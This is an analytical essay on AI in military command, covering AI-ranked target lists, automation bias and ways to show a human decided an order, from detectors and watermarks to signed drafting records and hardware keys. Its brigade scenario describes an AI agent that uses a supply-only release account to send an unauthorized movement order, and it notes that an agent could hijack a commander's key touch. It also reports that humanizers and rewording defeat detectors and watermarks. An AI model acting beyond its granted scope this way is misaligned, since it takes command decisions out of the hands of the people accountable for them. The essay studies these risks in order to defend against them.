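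According to Kane and Chaudhry, U.S. Central Command used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, through Maven to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. A target list usually reaches the forces as part of an order, so AI output can enter a genuine order through an attachment even if an officer wrote every word of the main text.

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in a video statement quoted by Newswav, "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but officers can review them in parallel. Fifty officers sharing the list and each working a 12-hour shift would have had 36 minutes for each target, while five would have had under four minutes.

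The number of reviewers is not public. Even Mike Rogers, who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, said he could not tell whether a person always approved a strike: "I don't have that kind of fidelity into it" (NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used*). He also said he was not looking for that level of detail.

### One order in three versions

Suppose a brigade orders a battalion to occupy a ridge by 1800, and the brigade's AI planning system writes the first draft. The wording the battalion receives is always the same, but it can reach the battalion in different ways.

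An AI-drafted order routes the battalion up the valley road. The commander remembers that engineers found mines there yesterday and rewrites the route and timings. The operations officer reviews the new text and releases it.

**The commander approves the order unread.** This time the system has the engineers' report and proposes the safer route itself. The commander finds the order in a queue of 20 and approves it after four seconds. The operations officer sees the approval and releases the order.

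A captain has given an AI agent access to a release account so that supply requests can go out overnight without waking anyone. Messages from this account need no further approval. The agent has been helping with the brigade's plan, treats the move to the ridge as the next step, and sends the order.

From then on, the three orders follow the same path. The server signs the message with the brigade's key because it came from an authorized account, and a relay station passes it on. The battalion's computer confirms that the signature is valid, the certificate is current and the order is new. The battalion belongs to this brigade. If its operator reads the grid reference back, the brigade's operator compares it with the copy on file and answers CORRECT. If the battalion telephones, the duty officer finds the order in the log and reads out the right destination. In all three cases, the battalion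 moves to the ridge.

A call to the commander personally could expose the agent's order, though not necessarily the unread one.

The agent's order is arguably not an order, since nobody entitled to command the battalion decided on the move or knew about it. But the battalion has no reason to suspect this. The account had permission to send messages in brigade's name, and the server could not detect that the captain intended only supply requests.

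The brigade's own files might look quite different:

| Record at brigade | Commander rewrites | Commander approves unread | AI agent sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft history | AI draft, then the commander's changes | AI draft, identical to the order | AI draft, identical to the order |
| Time open on the commander's screen | 20 minutes | 4 seconds | None |
| Approval | Commander's login | Commander's login | None |
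| Release | Operations officer's login | Operations officer's login | Release account, used by a program |
| Signature | Valid | Valid | Valid |

An investigator with all these records could probably work out what happened. But the brigade may not have kept them, and they can be misleading. The commander may have read a printed copy, or left the order open on the screen while talking to someone. If a captain pasted the AI's text into a new document, the draft history would begin with the captain. The release log might give only the name of the account, and an investigator could easily assume a person had logged in.

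### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' school in the southern city of Minab. Common Dreams reports that at least 175 people died, most of them children. It cites a New York Times report that Pentagon investigators had provisionally found American forces responsible and blamed a targeting mistake. Democratic lawmakers then asked the Pentagon whether Maven had helped identify the school as a target and, if so, whether a person had checked it.

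The causes are still disputed. Just Security notes that nobody has publicly attributed the strike to an AI error, and that commanders reportedly bypassed warnings that the intelligence was out of date. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) cites press reports in which American officials blamed old intelligence, unheeded warnings and too much reliance on AI. By 26 November the Pentagon had not released its findings.

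Palantir maintains there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). That claim leaves open whether Maven listed the school, because software that ranks targets from an old record may work as intended and still list a school.

Claude's role in the strike is unknown. The strike took place within the 24 hours in which Central Command reportedly used the model to generate and rank targets, but that timing does not show that Claude proposed this target. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, June 2026).

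The suggested causes could all have contributed. An old file could have described the building as military, software could have moved it up a list, and a hurried officer could have overridden a warning about the file's age. AI may also have had nothing to do with it, since armies bombed the wrong buildings because of old files long before they had language models.

No public evidence suggests that anyone forged or altered an order. If the order was genuine, the crew that fired would have found everything correct, including the coordinates, because they were those of the intended target. The B-52 crew near Kandahar in 2001 seems to have been in a similar position. Authenticating an order does not verify the data behind it, whether those data came from a tired analyst, a database or an AI system.

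In July 2026, lawmakers introduced a bill that would, for five years, require commanders to verify AI-generated targets against a non-AI source (Axios, *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons*, 2026). At Minab, such a check would have helped only if the second source had been more recent than the first.

### Automation bias in officers

Much of the worry about AI-drafted orders concerns automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it properly. The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is rejecting good advice because it came from a machine.

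*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) describes an experiment that could detect both. Its participants, 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries, learned a set of features and then used them to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After some practice, each person saw ten aircraft, five easier cases and then five harder ones.

Participants gave an answer, usually received a suggestion, and could then change their answer. The suggestion came from a human analyst or an AI algorithm, with high or low confidence, and was right or wrong, which made eight combinations. A control group got no suggestion. Someone who switches from a right answer to a wrong one after bad advice has relied on it too much, while someone who keeps a wrong answer after good advice has relied on it too little. The human analyst is a useful comparison because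 people may defer to any confident adviser, not just a machine.

Over-reliance was most common among people who knew a little about AI. Those who knew least were slightly more inclined to distrust it, and over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. If soldiers are similar, an army that gives a million people a chatbot and a short course may be moving many of them into the group most prone to over-rely on it.

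Evidence on military personnel is thinner. *What is Human in Judgment* (2026) reports a survey experiment comparing 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's officer academy, with a demographically similar sample of the public from several countries. The cadets' trust in an algorithm matched its reliability better than the public's did. This encouraging result counts against the idea that military habits of obedience extend to machines.

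But cadets answering a survey are not tired or frightened, and they have not used the same system for six months and found it right every time. They also have only a few features to check when deciding whether an aircraft is friendly or hostile, whereas a commander approving an order has dozens of statements to check. Kane and Chaudhry worry that people will defer to language models because their recommendations are articulate and include precise coordinates. A survey about aircraft would not pick up that effect.

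Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) give a much more alarming figure in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, writing that people in high-stakes settings accept automated recommendations 60 to 80% of the time even when these are demonstrably wrong. The range comes from earlier research, and applying it directly to commanders would be a mistake because the rate must depend heavily on how easy the errors are to see.

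How often a commander accepts bad drafts can matter more than modest improvements in the software. If 4 drafts in 200 contain a serious error and the commander accepts 70% of bad drafts, about three bad orders go out. Halving the software's error rate would cut that to between one and two. A commander who accepted only 20% of bad drafts would let through fewer than one, even with the original software.

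Expertise probably makes a large difference. According to a War on the Rocks article on exercises at the Marine Corps' staff college, students knew that language models make things up, and they were more likely to use them for subjects outside their own field. One artillery officer described using the tool when the exercise gave him a job other than artillery. This is natural because experts get less from the tool, but it means that officers rely on AI most in the subjects where they are least able to spot its mistakes.

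### Does it matter who worked out the order?

One reasonable view is that it doesn't matter who or what drafted an order, because the commander answers for it. As with any staff draft, the battalion needs a person who can refuse the plan and will face the consequences if it goes wrong.

Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, takes this view further and proposes that armies treat AI agents as subordinates under human commanders. Nichols accepts that an agent cannot be answerable in the way a person can, and concludes that the commander must own all the authority and risk. Such a rule has the practical advantage that a commander cannot blame the software for a disaster, as they could if authorship mattered. A battalion would also be foolish to refuse a good route past a minefield because a machine had found it.

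This argument works well when the commander has rewritten the draft. It is weaker when the commander has not read the draft, because punishment afterwards does not help a battalion that has already walked into the mines. It does not apply to the agent's order unless the commander is answerable for an order they neither saw nor authorized.

On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the U.S. House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses said human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. The commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists five witnesses from human rights groups, research institutes and a university, and none representing the Pentagon.

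The law of war requires qualitative judgments, such as whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive. In *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), Human Rights Watch argues that automation bias, opaque systems and statistical guesses all weaken people's ability to make such judgments, and that standards may slip as states get used to accepting a probability instead. In *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), the AI policy campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation predicts that short deadlines will turn supervision into rubber-stamping.

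Commanders also signed human drafts without reading them, but a captain who wrote such a draft had at least thought about the ridge and might have worried about the mines. If an AI system writes the order and the commander does not read it, possibly nobody has thought about it. The time needed to write orders also used to limit how many a headquarters could produce. A staff that can draft an operations order in 30 minutes can easily send its commander more orders than the commander can read.

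The best reason to care whether AI drafted an order seems to be that the commander may approve it without reading it carefully. The concern is mostly about the reading, so it would not apply to an AI draft that the commander had studied for 20 minutes. The evidence that approval has already become nominal is mostly indirect, since nobody outside the Pentagon knows how long officers spent on each target in Iran.

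American enlisted soldiers swear to obey the president and the officers appointed over them. Some of them might reasonably think that only a person who can be held to account may order them to kill or to risk their lives. They could refuse a machine's plan on these grounds even if it were better than a human commander's plan that they would follow. But soldiers can act on this view only if they know whether an order came from a person or a machine, and the battalion receives the same message either way.

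Taking orders from a machine is no longer far-fetched. Nichols cites a British officer who suggested making a robot a corporal with humans under its command. *AI as a Higher Headquarters* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) reports that the Army's staff college has used a language model as a virtual higher headquarters in an exercise. Unlike the battalion on its way to the ridge, the college's students could presumably find out what was playing their headquarters.

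An army cannot let each soldier decide which parts of the staff to obey, and a battalion that stops under fire to debate who wrote an order may get people killed. There also seems to be no good evidence of how many soldiers would refuse AI-written orders. But secrecy has a drawback even for an army that thinks objecting to such orders is mistaken. In Vietnam, false calls for artillery made gunners wary of genuine ones. Soldiers who learn that some of their orders come from an AI agent, and that they cannot tell which, may start to doubt even an order their commander spent 20 minutes rewriting.

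## Ways to show that a human decided, 2023 to 2026

To reassure soldiers who doubt their orders, an army would need evidence that a person had worked out an order, or had at least considered it properly. A signature cannot provide this, because a signed message can be identical no matter who or what wrote it. The evidence would have to come from the wording, from a record of how the staff produced the order, or from a key that only a person can operate. Engineers have worked on all three in recent years, but mostly for students' essays, news photographs and online accounts.

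### AI-text detectors

An AI-text detector is a program, often itself a language model, trained to distinguish human writing from AI writing. Pangram, a leading commercial detector, splits a text into segments, scores each one and then labels the whole text.

Suppose an army sends 10,000 orders, and an AI system worked out and wrote 500 of them. A detector that catches 90% of AI text and wrongly flags 5% of human text will flag 450 of those 500, along with 475 of the 9,500 orders that people wrote. A flagged order is therefore slightly more likely to have been written by a person than by the system. A pass is more informative, since the system wrote only 50 of the 9,075 orders that pass (about 0.6%).

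The same detector's alarms would be right much more often if AI wrote more of the orders. If AI wrote 4,000 of 10,000 orders, the detector would flag 3,600 of those and 300 human ones, so 92% of its alarms would be right. But to estimate that percentage, an army would have to know roughly how many of its orders come from AI, and no army has published such a figure.

Some detectors now have far lower error rates than this on ordinary text. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human texts and 200 AI texts, including research abstracts, news articles and Reddit posts. Both detectors classified all 400 correctly. But a detector that wrongly flags 1.5% of human texts would still have about a 5% chance of classifying all 200 human texts correctly. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 140 of the army's 9,500 human orders.

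Other tests had less favorable results. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared Pangram and GPTZero on 1,000 articles, and they disagreed about 118. Of the 500 articles that Pangram had labelled as AI, GPTZero labelled 108 as human. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), Pangram flagged 14.9% of original research abstracts from 2023 to 2025, and GPTZero flagged 8.9%. Some of those researchers had probably used AI, so not all of these were false alarms.

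Rewording reduces the detectors' accuracy much more. In the same study, both detectors missed more than 96% of AI-written text that had been run through a commercial "humanizer", a program that rewrites text to sound human. At that rate they would catch fewer than 20 of the army's 500 AI orders. In *Evaluating the Performance of AI Text Detectors* (2025), GPTZero's accuracy on text from the Chinese model DeepSeek fell from 94.1% for the original text to 82.3% after ordinary paraphrasing and 52% after humanizing. The study also noted that most detectors require a minimum length of text, which many radio orders would not reach.

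A staff officer who edits an AI draft may weaken the detector's evidence without meaning to hide anything. Detectors also often flag human writing. Pangram flagged 64 to 80% of researchers' own abstracts that had received only light AI editing. A commander who chose the ridge and had a chatbot tidy the grammar could easily have the order labeled as AI. If the AI system chose the ridge and a captain described the plan in his own words, the order would probably pass. Even a perfect detector of AI wording would identify only who drafted the order, so the battalion would still have to guess who made the decision.

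### Statistical watermarks

A watermark makes detection easier because the AI system marks its own text. In a scheme that Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduced in 2023, the software uses a secret key and the preceding words to sort the vocabulary into marked and unmarked words before it picks each new word. It then makes the marked words somewhat more likely. The sorting changes at every step, so a reader sees nothing odd, but anyone with the key can repeat it and count the marked words. (The system really works with tokens, which are words or parts of words.)

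*Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) gives the test. Let *m* be the number of words, *G* the number of marked words among them, and γ the share of the vocabulary that is marked at each step. The score is

z = (G − γm) / √(mγ(1 − γ))

The top line is the number of marked words beyond what chance would give, and the bottom line is the typical size of a chance variation. If half the vocabulary is marked, human text should contain about 50% marked words. Suppose the AI system's text contains 70%. Over 200 words, the score is

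(140 − 100) / √50 ≈ 5.7

and over 25 words it is

(17.5 − 12.5) / √6.25 = 2.0

Fewer than one in 100 million human texts should score 5.7 or higher, but about 2% will score 2.0 or higher. If the army's 9,500 human orders were all 25 words long, and it treated a score of 2.0 or higher as proof of AI, it would wrongly label about 200 of them as AI-written.

Military orders make this harder because software can mark a word only where alternatives exist. It cannot change a grid reference or reword a standard heading. If the format dictates half the words in a 200-word order, and 70% of the rest are marked, the expected count is 120 and the score drops from 5.7 to 2.8.

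The formula also flags human text more often than it should. *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) found this in texts of 200 words, and *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) describes the same problem. The test treats each word as a separate coin toss, but an order may repeat a stock phrase ten times. If the phrase happens to contain marked words, the test counts them every time. *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) proposes statistical tests that keep false alarms closer to the intended rate, and an army would be wise to use one of them.

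A stronger preference for marked words would produce a higher score. According to *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), it also makes the watermark harder to remove but degrades the text, which is a poor trade in an order that has to be clear. Rewording removes marks because the person choosing the new words does not know the key. *A Semantic Invariant Robust Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) describes a scheme designed to survive rewording, but states that the scheme can't guarantee the false-alarm rate for unusual kinds of text, which surely include a five-paragraph operations order.

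If an army runs its own planning system, it can watermark everything the system writes. A high watermark-detection score on a long order would then be good evidence that the system drafted it, at least before anyone edited it. But a low score would prove little, because a captain might have used a different model that adds no watermark.

### Signed records of drafting

An army could also record each step in producing an order and send the record with the order. The best-known standard for such records is C2PA, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, a group of technology and media companies. Publishers use it mainly for pictures and video. Each camera or editing program that supports C2PA attaches a list of what it did, including any use of generative AI, and signs the list together with a hash of the content. When another program edits the file, it adds its own signed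 list, which refers to the earlier one.

For the order to occupy the ridge, the planning system could sign its first draft at 1400, the word processor could sign a record that the commander's account changed the route at 1420, and the release server could sign the final text at 1500. The battalion could then see, as an investigator might from the brigade's own files, that the commander's account had changed an AI draft. It could also check that nobody had altered these records afterwards.

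A signed record is a large improvement on a bare signature, but it is only as reliable as the program that signs it. The program may correctly record that the commander's account made a change, even though a captain was at the keyboard. A captain could also retype the AI system's plan from another screen, and the record would show a human typing every word. If someone removes the record, the recipient cannot tell whether AI was involved. The army could prevent that by refusing orders with no record, but units would then reject some genuine orders when the software failed.

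Records also take time to transmit. Sending three of the new quantum-resistant signatures over a slow radio link would take about 46 seconds, not counting the history. For a patrol, it would make more sense to leave the record at brigade and send only a short reference to it.

### Personhood credentials

Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, proposed a way for people to prove online that they are people. *Personhood Credentials* (2025), a later design study with a similar title, describes three parties. An issuer checks that the user is a real person and gives them a credential. In some systems the issuer identifies people by their irises. The user then shows a website or other service that they hold a credential, without disclosing personal information. A zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical way of showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else,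 keeps the user anonymous.

An army mostly doesn't want orders to be anonymous, because a recipient needs to know that the person behind an order had the right to give it. It also already meets people before issuing them identity cards. But the method could be useful for orders that an enemy might capture. A headquarters could issue a credential to each officer entitled to release orders, and a battalion receiving an order could verify that one of those officers had approved it without learning which one.

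A personhood credential shows that its issuer once dealt with a real person, but does not by itself show that the person is using it now. An officer could let an AI agent use the credential, just as a colonel can leave a card and PIN with a captain. The battalion would then receive a valid proof of personhood for an order that no person had seen.

### Keys that need a touch, and screens that can be trusted

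Security keys, which many people plug into a laptop to log in, deal with part of this problem. Under the widely used FIDO2 standard, the device can refuse to sign until someone touches it. Some models also require a PIN or a matching fingerprint. The signed data record whether the device was touched and whether it checked a PIN or fingerprint, and the manufacturer can certify which model produced the signature. If the device signs the hash of an order, the battalion can check that somebody touched the device for that particular signature. An AI agent that has taken over the commander's computer can't provide the touch itself unless someone has attached a motor to press the device.

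The person who touches the key may still be approving the wrong thing. An agent could wait until the commander was about to sign a leave form, then send the order to the device before the form. The commander would see the light flash, as expected, and touch the key.

A trusted display prevents this because the signing device shows the text on its own screen and signs only what it shows. Abadi and colleagues wanted something similar on their smart card in 1990, and hardware wallets for cryptocurrency now work this way for simple payments. But a 6,000-word order would fill 120 pages on a screen that holds 50 words, and few commanders would read that many pages attentively. A tablet-sized device would be better, provided it did nothing but display and sign orders and ran no software that the drafting system could change.

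Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, lost about $1.5 billion in February 2025 partly because its staff did not have a display like this. Thieves had altered the web page where employees reviewed transfers so that it showed an ordinary payment. Several employees approved the transfer with separate hardware devices, whose screens did not show in plain terms what the transaction would do. The approvers were all human and present, and requiring more of them would have helped only if one had seen the real transaction.

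### Separate keys for AI agents

Giving an AI agent its own key may be more useful for limiting what the agent can do than for catching it. A certificate can list which kinds of message a key may sign. Suppose the captain's overnight agent had a key valid only for supply requests. When the agent sent the order to occupy the ridge, the server would have rejected it. If the server had let it through by mistake, the battalion's computer would have rejected it.

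This works only if the agent has no access to any officer's key, so officers need devices that require a touch to use the key. The army also has to sort its messages carefully, because an agent limited to supply messages could still give a battalion good reason to go to a ridge by announcing that its fuel will arrive there at 1800.

Once both kinds of key are in use, a battalion could require an officer's signature on every order to move or fire, and make the agent's signature on the draft optional. This would stop an agent from issuing such orders alone. An officer could still hide the agent's part by copying its text into a new message.

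### Approval by two people

Requiring two officers to approve each order makes it less likely that an order goes out unread. If each officer approves 20% of orders without reading them, and they do so independently, 4% go out unread. But they may skip the same orders, because both are busiest on the same nights or because the second officer relies on the first one's approval. If the second officer skips 60% of the orders the first skipped, 12% go out unread.

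Two officers who read the same AI summary of an order are not fully independent, so the second officer's review adds much less. The same is true of the two officers who turn the keys in a missile bunker if both read the same piece of paper. It would be better to give the second officer a different source, such as the engineers' map, and ask whether the route crosses any minefields.

### Present, reading, understanding, originating

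A touch, a fingerprint or a second signature shows at most that a person was present. Showing that the person read the order is harder. The software can record that an order was on the screen for 20 minutes, but the commander might have been doing something else. It could ask him to type in the destination before he signs, which would catch an approval made four seconds after the order appeared, but he would soon learn to look for the destination and ignore the rest.

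A headquarters could learn more by slipping deliberately faulty drafts into the commander's queue. Airports similarly add fake images of weapons to the X-rays that security staff inspect. If the commander rejected 18 of 20 faulty drafts, the headquarters could conclude that he probably catches between 68% and 99% of errors of that kind. This is evidence about his habits rather than about any particular order. The headquarters would also have to be very sure it could stop any faulty draft he approved from going out.

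A commander's understanding of an order shows best in conversation, for instance when the battalion telephones to ask what to do if a bridge is down. Confirmation briefings test the subordinates' understanding by having them explain the order back. A signature probably cannot show such understanding. A transcript could, but an AI system can also answer the battalion's questions, so the battalion would need to know that the commander was answering unaided.

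One possible way to show that a decision originated with the commander is for him to write down its basic form ("take the ridge, avoid the valley") before the planning system starts work, sign it, and have an independent server record the time. This would show that the headquarters had the idea before the system produced its draft, but the commander might still have got it from a chatbot on another computer, or from a captain who had used one. The only convincing evidence would be that he had no access to an AI system while he was thinking. An army could arrange this in an exam, but it would be unreasonable to make a commander plan a real battle without an AI system that might notice a minefield he had missed.

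These methods are best at showing that a human was present, which matters least to a soldier who wonders whether anyone has thought about the order. An army that cares about thoughtful orders should probably spend less on proving who came up with them and more on giving commanders time to read them.

### Rules that require a human decision

Governments have adopted rules that assume it is possible to say whether a human decided. The main American rule on autonomous weapons, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, dates from 2012. The current version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) cites a Congressional Research Service analyst who explains that this does not mean manual control. A person might assess the situation and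 decide to deploy a weapon, which could then operate by itself.

The directive covers weapon systems, so a program that only drafts orders for human units probably falls outside it. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive its review process for urgent military need. *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, part of the defense authorization act for 2026, requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about each waiver. Basumallik and colleagues add that the Pentagon has 30 days to do so and must give its reasons in unclassified form.

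In the defence authorization act for 2025, the U.S. Congress set a policy that the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards (*FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*). The section lists three ways this could happen: AI might affect how the weapons function, affect how the forces check that a message comes from their commanders, or weaken the principle that carrying out the president's decisions takes "positive human actions".

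The section rightly treats authentication and human action as separate safeguards, since a message can pass authentication without any evidence that a human acted. But it protects only the human actions that carry out the president's decision. Two officers who verify the message and turn their keys would satisfy it. It does not address how the president reached the decision, so a president who approved an AI system's recommendation within a minute would not obviously breach it. The section is also only a statement of policy and sets no penalty.

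On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on a similar principle. Both leaders wanted to keep "human control over the decision" to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). The national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the two countries had never said this together before, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that China's official summary echoed the point. "Control over the decision" is broader than Congress's wording because it seems to cover the choice itself as well as the steps that follow.

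In June 2026 Donald Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directed the Pentagon to adopt AI faster and to update the directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days, then review it every year. It replaced Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security and the attached guidance, which had forbidden agencies to use AI to remove humans from actions critical to the president's nuclear decisions. The statement of policy in the 2025 act still stands, because a president cannot repeal it by memorandum.

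The new memorandum keeps commanders "responsible and accountable" for lawful use. Nguyen and Horowitz point out in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that this leaves accountability inside the chain of command rather than with outside regulators. An updated directive may not settle much either, since people disagree about what it covers. Tan (2026) complains in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

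Congress has considered firmer rules. On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence act for 2027 that would prohibit the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the draft would not ban AI from choosing nuclear targets, a ban that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill. AI could therefore shape every option presented to the president, as long as a human chose among them. The House draft, according to Basumallik and colleagues, would require procedures to identify the human commanders or operators responsible for authorizing, supervising and ending the use of force by AI-enabled systems. Both were still drafts in July.

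In September 2026 two Democrats, Representative Ted Lieu and Senator Ed Markey, wrote to Trump before he was due to meet Xi. The Hitavada's *Urge China to keep humans over AI in nukes, say US lawmakers* (2026) reports that they asked him to secure a Chinese commitment to human control of nuclear launches. Trump and Xi reached an understanding on military AI when they met in Shenzhen in November. Lawder and Chiacu's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, counted it among the trip's main achievements.

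*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (The News International, 2026) quotes Bessent's account that humans "should always be involved" in any military decisions AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions. This covers far more than nuclear weapons but sets a weaker requirement. In 2024 humans were to control the decision, whereas in Bessent's version AI decides and humans are involved. A commander who approves a target list after four seconds would be involved, though few people would call that control. Bessent was speaking off the cuff, however, so his wording may not mean much.

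### Could anyone verify compliance?

*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the Shenzhen agreement will work. The agreement would be very hard to verify. Under New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons until it expired in February 2026, inspectors could visit a missile base and count warheads. Inspectors can't count decisions made at a headquarters in the same way. China could show American inspectors a console with two keys that only people can turn, and they could confirm that it needed two people. But they would not learn who had drawn up the target list, and China could change the software after they left.

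A state that wanted to prove compliance could offer logs, signed drafting records and a look at its command software. This would reveal what an enemy most wants to know, such as how long the leadership takes to decide and where its orders come from. The other side would also have to trust that the logs came from the real system rather than a copy set up to show visitors.

*Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, suggests that agreements on AI and nuclear weapons may have more potential than other kinds of arms control, which are doing badly. This is plausible, because leaders have their own reasons to keep launch decisions away from machines, and Soviet officials turned down a fully automatic system without any treaty. Even a statement that cannot be verified may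 help officers who argue against automation in their own countries.

Verification is easier within one country. If Congress passed the Senate committee's draft, the military would have to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, and an investigator could compare those records with the approval log. The House draft would at least provide a name. Both drafts would help people who examine an order afterwards, but a battalion commander who has to be on the ridge by 1800 doesn't have time to inspect brigade's files at 1500.

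### What recipients can judge for themselves

Without knowing who wrote the order, the battalion can still judge whether it is lawful, whether it fits what the commander is trying to achieve, and whether the reasons for it make sense.

Legality comes first because a soldier must refuse a manifestly unlawful order even if the commander considered it carefully. How well recipients can judge legality depends on what they can see. A mortar platoon ordered to shell a building knows enough to stop and report the order if it can see children in the yard. A missile crew several hundred kilometres away has only the coordinates. An army that wants distant crews to catch unlawful orders would have to send them more information, such as a recent picture of the target and the date of the intelligence behind the order.

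The battalion can check whether an order fits the commander's intent, a short statement of the operation's purpose and the result the commander wants. American orders include one so that subordinates can act sensibly when the plan breaks down. Suppose the intent is to keep the valley road open for a supply convoy until midnight. An order to occupy the ridge above the road would fit, but the battalion should query an order to blow up the bridge on that road. The order might be a forgery, a misheard word or a mistake by an AI system, or the commander might have changed his mind because enemy tanks are coming up the road. The battalion can cover all of these possibilities with one question to brigade, whereas a detector result of "probably AI" would give it no specific question to ask.

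A poor fit between an order and the commander's intent is only a reason to ask about the order, because brigade often knows things the battalion does not. A good fit is also weak evidence that a human decided, because a planning system given the commander's intent will produce orders that match it, including some with an error in the route.

Reasons can help with such errors if they include facts the battalion can check. Call-backs show that an AI system's reasons can sound as convincing as a commander's, so the battalion should focus less on how well brigade argues and more on what it claims about the ground. Brigade could make a call unnecessary by adding one line to the order, such as "Valley road mined; engineers' report, 0900." If the battalion's own engineers say they cleared the road at noon, the battalion should tell brigade before taking the longer route, whether the outdated information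 came from a captain's map or an AI system's file.
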